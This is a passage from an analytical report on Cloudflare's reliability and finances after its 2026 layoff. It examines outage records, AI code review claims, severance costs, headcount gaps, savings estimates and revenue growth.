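Cloudflare had several network incidents in the months before the job cuts. On 18 November 2025, a bug in the software that generates a file for its bot-detection product disrupted much of its network (Cloudflare, 2025). Most core traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, but full service did not return until 17:06, according to a passage quoted in Gruber (2025). A second large outage on 5 December lasted about 25 minutes. On 22 January, an error in an automated routing policy at the Miami data centre sent incorrect routing information to other networks.

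Tuber and Trumic wrote in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that Cloudflare accidentally withdrew some customers' routes that day, cutting their connections to the internet. The faulty change was meant to automate a task that customers had requested by hand. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the failure.

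As of 13 August, Cloudflare's list of incident reports showed no new outage since the spring. But the list left out the February outage, so it may also have missed outages after the layoff.

Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) counts every incident on Cloudflare's public status page, however small:

| Month in 2026 | Incidents | Share of hours with an open incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 90 | 41% |
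| May | 86 | 79% |
| June | 89 | 71% |
| July | 95 | 32% |
| August | 78 | 33% |
| September | 92 | 100% |

Cloudflare averaged 88 incidents a month from May to September, almost the same as in April. The count shows no massive improvement, but it is a crude measure. A delay in one minor feature counts as much as a global outage, and one unresolved problem can keep an incident open for weeks. Cloudflare's traffic and product range also grew during these months, which would tend to produce more incidents even if each service became more reliable. April alone is also too short a baseline for the period before the layoff.

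From May, according to Reimann's post, an AI agent assessed more than 200 of the company's internal incident reports, and 93% of them covered incidents that were minor, purely internal or declared as a precaution. That leaves at least 14 more serious incidents in roughly three months. Without the same figure for an earlier period, we can't tell whether this is an improvement.

### Why the incident record can't settle the cause

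Even a clear improvement could have had several causes. Six days before the layoff, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced the end of a reliability programme that had taken more than two quarters. Many settings changes used to reach the whole network at once. Cloudflare now releases most of them gradually, watches for problems and reverses bad changes automatically. If a service can't read a new settings file, it keeps using the old one. These are conventional engineering safeguards, and they could prevent a repeat of the November outage without AI.

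AI was also part of the programme, since agents enforce the Codex rules. Cloudflare wrote that these rules would have blocked the code behind the November and December outages. But it wrote some of the rules in response to those outages, so blocking that code is an easy test. A harder test would be whether the agents catch kinds of faults that no rule yet covers.

The number of problems the agents flag does not show whether AI took over the work. InfoQ described nearly 250,000 "potential bugs", but Reimann's more exact figure is close to 230,000 departures from engineering standards. Missing documentation, for example, can be a departure without being a bug. Only about 16,000 of the departures, or 7%, broke a rule strict enough for the system to withhold approval.

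The AI code reviewers' first full month of results began on 10 March, so a test of AI review should compare the periods before and after March. Comparing the periods before and after 7 May mostly tests whether losing a fifth of the staff made the network less reliable. The two effects could also cancel out, if AI prevented some failures while the loss of experienced people caused others.

Large outages are also rare. If they happened at random and averaged two a year, Cloudflare would have a 37% chance of going any six months without one. Neither six months without a large outage nor a single outage would therefore be strong evidence for or against Prince's claim about AI.

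### Which measurements would help

Cloudflare could test whether AI makes staff more productive by giving a new tool to randomly chosen teams several months before the others. It could then compare how much useful work each group finished and how much of that work they later had to correct. It can no longer do this for the first version of Cloudflare OS, which everyone received in May, but it could for later versions.

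To test whether AI took over the work of people who left, Cloudflare would need to list what they did and find out who or what does it now. For example, a finance team might lose 12 people who together worked 1,920 hours a month. If contractors now do 500 of those hours, the remaining staff cover 300 through overtime, and the company has dropped tasks that took 400, AI can have taken over at most 720 hours, or 37.5%. Ordinary software might account for some of those 720 hours.

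Cloudflare would need to measure quality separately, because a bad audit can take fewer hours than a good one. It could give its AI auditors a mix of old records, some in which human auditors had found problems and some known to be clean, and count the missed problems and false alarms. To measure reliability, it could record whether an AI reviewer, a human colleague or the gradual release system caught each dangerous change. Cloudflare probably already has much of this information, since it tracks its AI reviews closely and keeps detailed incident reports.

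## Costs, staff numbers and results after the cut

Cloudflare beat its own revenue forecast in both quarters it has reported since the layoff. By the third quarter, revenue was growing 39% a year, and the adjusted operating margin had risen from 11.4% to 17.5%. Under GAAP, though, the company still made an operating loss, which was larger than a year earlier.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
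| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $639.8 million | $696.1 million | $782.5 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $73.1 million | $96.1 million | $137.1 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 11.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| The same margin in 2025 | 11.7% | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| GAAP operating loss | $62.0 million | $205.7 million | $67.9 million |
| Employees at end of quarter | about 5,500 | 4,700 | no figure |

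The second-quarter results come from the August release by Cloudflare (2026), and the headcount of 4,700 comes from a transcript of the call that followed, StatementDog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The third-quarter GAAP loss comes from a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *Cloudflare第三季度总营收同比增长39%* (2026). AlphaSense's *Cloudflare Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the November call, has the other third-quarter results but no September headcount.

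### The loss under standard accounting

Cloudflare's adjusted operating profit grew by $64 million between the first quarter and the third, while its GAAP operating loss grew by about $6 million. The second-quarter loss was very large because of the restructuring charge, without which it would have been about $55 million. Further charges can't account for much of the third-quarter loss, because in August Cloudflare expected them to total no more than $14 million for the rest of the year.

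The rest of the difference came from other costs that the adjusted results leave out, presumably mostly share-based pay. These costs were $135 million in the first quarter, about $151 million in the second and, if Cloudflare kept to its August estimate for restructuring, at least $191 million in the third. That would be an increase of more than 40% in two quarters, even though Cloudflare had just cut a fifth of its staff. Cloudflare may have given large share awards to new salespeople and executives, or to engineers it feared losing after the layoff. In the last case, some of the increase would be a cost of the layoff that the restructuring charge doesn't include.

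Cloudflare's operating loss was also larger relative to revenue than a year earlier. Cloudflare (2025) reported a GAAP operating loss of $37.5 million for the third quarter of 2025, or 6.7% of revenue. A year later the loss was 8.7% of revenue, or about 7% excluding restructuring costs, if the full $14 million of those costs fell in that quarter. By this measure, the layoff had not yet made Cloudflare more profitable.

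Even so, Cloudflare expected to report its first GAAP profit in the fourth quarter, according to AlphaSense. In June it had promised one by 2028 at the latest. In August, Seifert told investors that the company was already close, because its second-quarter net loss would have been around $18 million without the restructuring charge (Earnings Whispers, *Cloudflare, Inc. Q2 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The net loss that quarter was about $36 million smaller than the operating loss, probably because of interest on the company's $4.2 billion in cash and securities. Cloudflare could therefore report a net profit while its operations still lost money.

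### What the layoff cost

Cloudflare recorded $151 million in severance and other restructuring charges in the second quarter and had paid $99 million of it by the end of June. Seifert raised the full-year estimate from May's $140–150 million to as much as $165 million, and the cash portion from $105–110 million to as much as $130 million. At those upper limits, the share-based portion would be about $35 million, the bottom of its original range, so the entire increase is in cash.

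Seifert explained the overrun by saying the company had "prioritized speed of resolution, particularly internationally", but gave no details. He probably meant that Cloudflare paid some employees abroad extra to agree to leave quickly, which can save an employer months of consultation and notice. If the cuts fell evenly, about 500 of the people who left worked outside the United States. If all of the extra $20 million to $25 million went to them, they would have received an average of $40,000 to $50,000 each.

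The payments also came early. Cloudflare had promised base pay for the 238 days left in the year, and only 54 of them had passed by 30 June. Monthly payments would have covered less than a quarter of the severance by then, but Cloudflare had paid about three-quarters of the expected cash, so most people must have received a lump sum.

Cloudflare's severance payments matched what the departing staff would have earned by December, so the company spent about as much on their base pay in 2026 as if they had stayed. Until January 2027, it saved only on things like bonuses and benefits. This helps explain how Cloudflare could announce more than $100 million of severance in May without changing its forecast of free cash flow for the year. The adjusted results benefited sooner because they exclude severance.

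### Why headcount fell by only 800

If Cloudflare had 5,500 employees at the end of March and cut 1,100, it should have had 4,400. It reported 4,700 at the end of June. Both headcounts appear to be rounded, so the actual gap could be anywhere from 200 to 400 people. Seifert gave the June figure without explaining the gap.

New hires could easily fill the gap, since Cloudflare had added around 340 people in the first quarter alone. If one in ten employees resigns each year, Cloudflare would also have to replace more than 100 people a quarter, so it would need over 400 new hires to end up 300 above the expected number.

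Some of the people Cloudflare cut may also still have been employees on 30 June. Workers in several European countries stay on the payroll during a notice period that can last for months, and Cloudflare did not expect to complete the plan until the end of September. This would explain the whole gap only if about 300 of the roughly 500 people cut outside the United States were still on notice on that date. Seifert's remark about resolving cases quickly makes that less likely, though the remark would also be consistent with faster settlements in July.

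The summer interns are a third possibility, but Cloudflare can't have counted them all. It planned to hire 1,111, and subtracting that many from 4,700 would leave fewer than 3,600 regular employees, far fewer than the layoff would have left.

A September headcount would help to distinguish between these explanations. The number should have fallen over the summer if many people were still on notice in June and were not replaced, but it should have kept rising if new recruits filled the gap.

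### Was the layoff about saving money?

Cloudflare's forecast on the day of the layoff is the best evidence that the company wanted to keep some of the savings. Compared with February, it raised its 2026 revenue forecast by $19 million and its forecast of adjusted profit per share by about 8 cents. On 375 million shares, that is $30 million more profit after tax, or roughly $37 million before tax at the 20% rate the company uses in its forecasts. Profit can't normally rise by twice as much as revenue unless costs fall. Higher interest income could explain part of the difference, but lower running costs are the obvious reason.

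At Cloudflare's gross margin of about 73%, the additional revenue would add $14 million to gross profit, and the other $23 million of extra profit would come from lower costs. If each person who left had cost $145,000 to $200,000 a year, the layoff removed $105 million to $144 million of employment costs from the adjusted results for the rest of 2026. On that estimate, Cloudflare planned to keep only about a fifth of the savings as extra profit that year.

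Some of the remainder had to cover the fall in gross margin, of which 2.1 percentage points were new to investors in May. If Cloudflare expected that part of the fall to last, it would cost the company about $45 million over the remaining three quarters. This estimate is too high to the extent that Cloudflare had only moved traffic costs out of marketing. But the sceptics have a point even about the money that did not add to profit, because the layoff let Cloudflare absorb a rising cost without lowering its profit forecast.

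The later forecasts look different:

| Forecast for 2026 (middle of range) | May | August | November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $2,809 million | $2,867 million | $2,963.5 million |
| Adjusted operating profit | $419.5 million | $444 million | $462.5 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 14.9% | 15.5% | 15.6% |

Between May and November, Cloudflare raised its revenue forecast by about $155 million and its profit forecast by $43 million, or 28 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. A company that only wanted to maximise that year's profit could have kept more of the extra revenue. In the third quarter, revenue was $46 million above the August forecast, but adjusted operating profit was less than $8 million above it. Cloudflare seems to have spent about $20 million more than planned on running costs.

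Adjusted running costs, which cover sales, marketing, research and administration, rose from about $393 million in the first quarter to $413 million in the second and $429 million in the third. As a share of revenue, they fell from 61% to 55%. This fits the founders' claim that they wanted to spend the money differently. It also fits the explanation that Cloudflare cut costs while its other spending was rising fast.

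Cloudflare spent a growing share of its cash on computing. Network spending rose from about $49 million in the second quarter, or 7% of revenue, to $117 million in the third, or 15%. That increase was larger than what the layoff could save in three months. Free cash flow in the third quarter was $82.1 million, only 9% more than a year before, though adjusted operating profit had risen by 60%. Network spending varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and Cloudflare did not change its full-year forecast for it after these results, so the jump was no surprise. But it gives some support to Morningstar's view that Cloudflare was trading salaries for infrastructure.

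When Jonathan Ho, an analyst at William Blair, asked in August how Cloudflare would reach a GAAP profit, Seifert listed automation and Cloudflare OS among the steps the company was taking, along with faster revenue growth. His answer suggests that savings mattered in the layoff, though it doesn't prove they were the reason for it.

### The rise in administrative costs

Adjusted general and administrative costs rose 20%, from $63.6 million in the first quarter to $76.3 million in the second. They accounted for nearly two-thirds of the rise in all running costs that quarter, although Prince had said that AI could do much of the general and administrative work. They also rose from 10% to 11% of revenue, compared with Cloudflare's long-term target of 3% to 5%.

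Seifert reported the increase in August without giving a reason. The adjusted figures exclude severance, so that can't be the cause. Cloudflare may have paid lawyers and consultants for reorganisation work that it didn't count as restructuring, or paid contractors to cover for people who had left. It may also have charged more of its AI bill to administration.

The merger of Cloudflare's operations staff into one group could have the same effect. If people moved to that group from the sales and engineering budgets, their pay might now count as administration, without raising total costs. Sales, marketing and research together cost only 2% more than in the first quarter, which fits this explanation, but a legal settlement or some other one-off cost could explain the rise in administration costs just as well.

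The layoff should have lowered these costs somewhat, even though it applied for only 54 of the quarter's 91 days. One quarter is too short to show that it didn't lower them. But so far these figures don't support Cloudflare's claim that AI has made its administration much cheaper.

### How much Cloudflare saves

Cloudflare has not said how much it expects to save each year. The savings depend mostly on how much the people who left had cost, and the table below uses two assumptions about that figure. The lower, $145,000 a person, is roughly the average base pay that the original severance estimate implies. The higher, $200,000, adds bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and equipment, and matches the Barclays estimate of $220 million in total.

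| | $145,000 a person | $200,000 a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly saving on 1,100 jobs | $160 million | $220 million |
| Time to recover $130 million in cash | 10 months | 7 months |
| Time to recover the full $165 million charge | 12 months | 9 months |
| Yearly saving on 800 jobs | $116 million | $160 million |
| Time to recover $130 million in cash | 13 months | 10 months |

In the first three rows, the layoff pays back its cash cost between December 2026 and March 2027, counting from mid-May. Later departures, particularly abroad, make that date slightly later. The last two rows account for the 300 extra employees in June, assuming they were all new recruits who cost as much as the people who left. If Cloudflare keeps hiring until it returns to its previous headcount, the yearly saving on staff will disappear, and the company will have spent up to $165 million on replacing employees.

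The savings are hard to find in the results because Cloudflare's margin normally improves during the year. The adjusted operating margin rose by 2.4 percentage points from the first quarter to the second in both 2025, when there was no mass layoff, and 2026. The increases differed only in the third quarter, when the margin rose by 1.2 points in 2025 and 3.7 points in 2026. The extra 2.5 points were worth about $20 million in that quarter, or $78 million over a full year.

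That is between a third and a half of the estimated saving, and the layoff may not account for all of it. Fast revenue growth also raises margins, because costs such as office rent don't rise with every new customer. But gross margin fell by 0.7 points in the third quarter, so running costs must have fallen, as a share of revenue, by more than the operating margin rose.

### Hiring, interns and the forecast for 2027

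Prince guessed in May that Cloudflare would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. For that to happen, the company must grow from 4,700 employees to more than 5,500, an increase of at least 17%. If it grew at the same pace as in 2025, when it added 893 employees, it would pass 5,500 in late May 2027.

The internship programme could supply many of them. The early-career builders in Cloudflare's October count numbered about 750, roughly two-thirds of its goal of 1,111, and Prince expected most interns to receive full-time offers. If 600 of them accepted and joined in 2027, they would make up three-quarters of the necessary increase. But many interns still have to finish their degrees, and Cloudflare has not said how many offers it made or how many were accepted.

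According to AlphaSense, Prince said in November that Cloudflare was shifting its recruitment towards builders and sellers and using AI to make measurement and administrative work more efficient, and that it was not simply trying to reduce headcount. The company also said it was expanding its sales organisation. These are statements of intent. The number of open positions, which Prince called a record in May, is not much better evidence, because a company can advertise a job for months without filling it, and people who leave create openings too.

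Even if headcount passes its old peak, Cloudflare will employ far fewer people relative to its revenue. Suppose revenue grows by 30% in 2027, to about $3.85 billion, and the company ends the year with 5,600 employees. That is $688,000 of revenue per employee, compared with $420,000 in 2025. At the 2025 ratio, it would need more than 9,000 people. Prince's forecast could therefore come true even if AI, or simply tighter management, led to thousands fewer jobs than the old way of working would have created.

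There is no sign of a second large layoff. Seifert's August estimate left at most $14 million for restructuring in the rest of 2026. The May cuts cost about $150,000 a person, so that sum would pay for fewer than 100 more departures on similar terms, even if Cloudflare had no remaining costs from the first round. AlphaSense mentions no further cuts in its summary of the November call. Neither source would show a few dismissals in one team, or jobs that Cloudflare left unfilled after resignations.

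### Why faster growth doesn't show that the layoff worked

Much of the revenue that Cloudflare reported after the layoff came from contracts it had signed earlier. At the end of June, customers had committed to $2.73 billion of revenue that Cloudflare had not yet earned, known as remaining performance obligations. This was 7% more than three months before, so the total at the end of March, five weeks before the layoff, was about $2.55 billion. If 64% of the March total was due within a year, the same share as in June, and was spread evenly, it would bring in about $410 million a quarter, or 59% of the revenue in the second quarter and 52% in the third.

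Revenue can also grow faster without any new sales work. Under what Cloudflare calls a "pool of funds" contract, a customer commits a sum of money and spends it on whichever products it likes. Seifert said in August that customers were using up these pools faster and renewing them, and that this made revenue harder to forecast from one quarter to the next. A customer that signed in January and launched a popular AI service in July would raise third-quarter revenue whether or not Cloudflare had laid anyone off.

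Demand was rising for reasons largely unrelated to how Cloudflare organised its staff. Prince told investors that more than half of the traffic on its network in the second quarter was not human, a level he had expected in 2027. The platform grew from 7.4 million developers in June to more than 10 million by the November call. MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge in nearly 4 years* (2026) attributed the third-quarter growth to demand for protection against AI-driven threats, which had worsened in the preceding weeks.

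Growth was already accelerating before the layoff, from 31% in the third quarter of 2025 to 34% in the first quarter of 2026. A further rise to 39% could be the same trend continuing.

New business is a better test of the cut's effect than revenue, because salespeople won it after losing their support staff. Prince said in August that bookings from new customers had grown at the fastest rate in more than five years, and that Cloudflare was also finding potential customers faster. Contracted revenue due within a year grew by 34%, 35% and 37% in the first three quarters of 2026. Growth in total contracted revenue slowed from 38% in the second quarter to 34% in the third, perhaps only because customers chose shorter contracts.

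Jefferies had thought the layoff could hurt growth in the near term, but any harm was evidently too small to show in these figures. They don't show whether Cloudflare would have grown by 35% or by 45% if it had kept everyone. Some kinds of damage would also take longer to appear. A salesperson can close a deal in June that a solution engineer prepared in April, and a weak internal audit may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.
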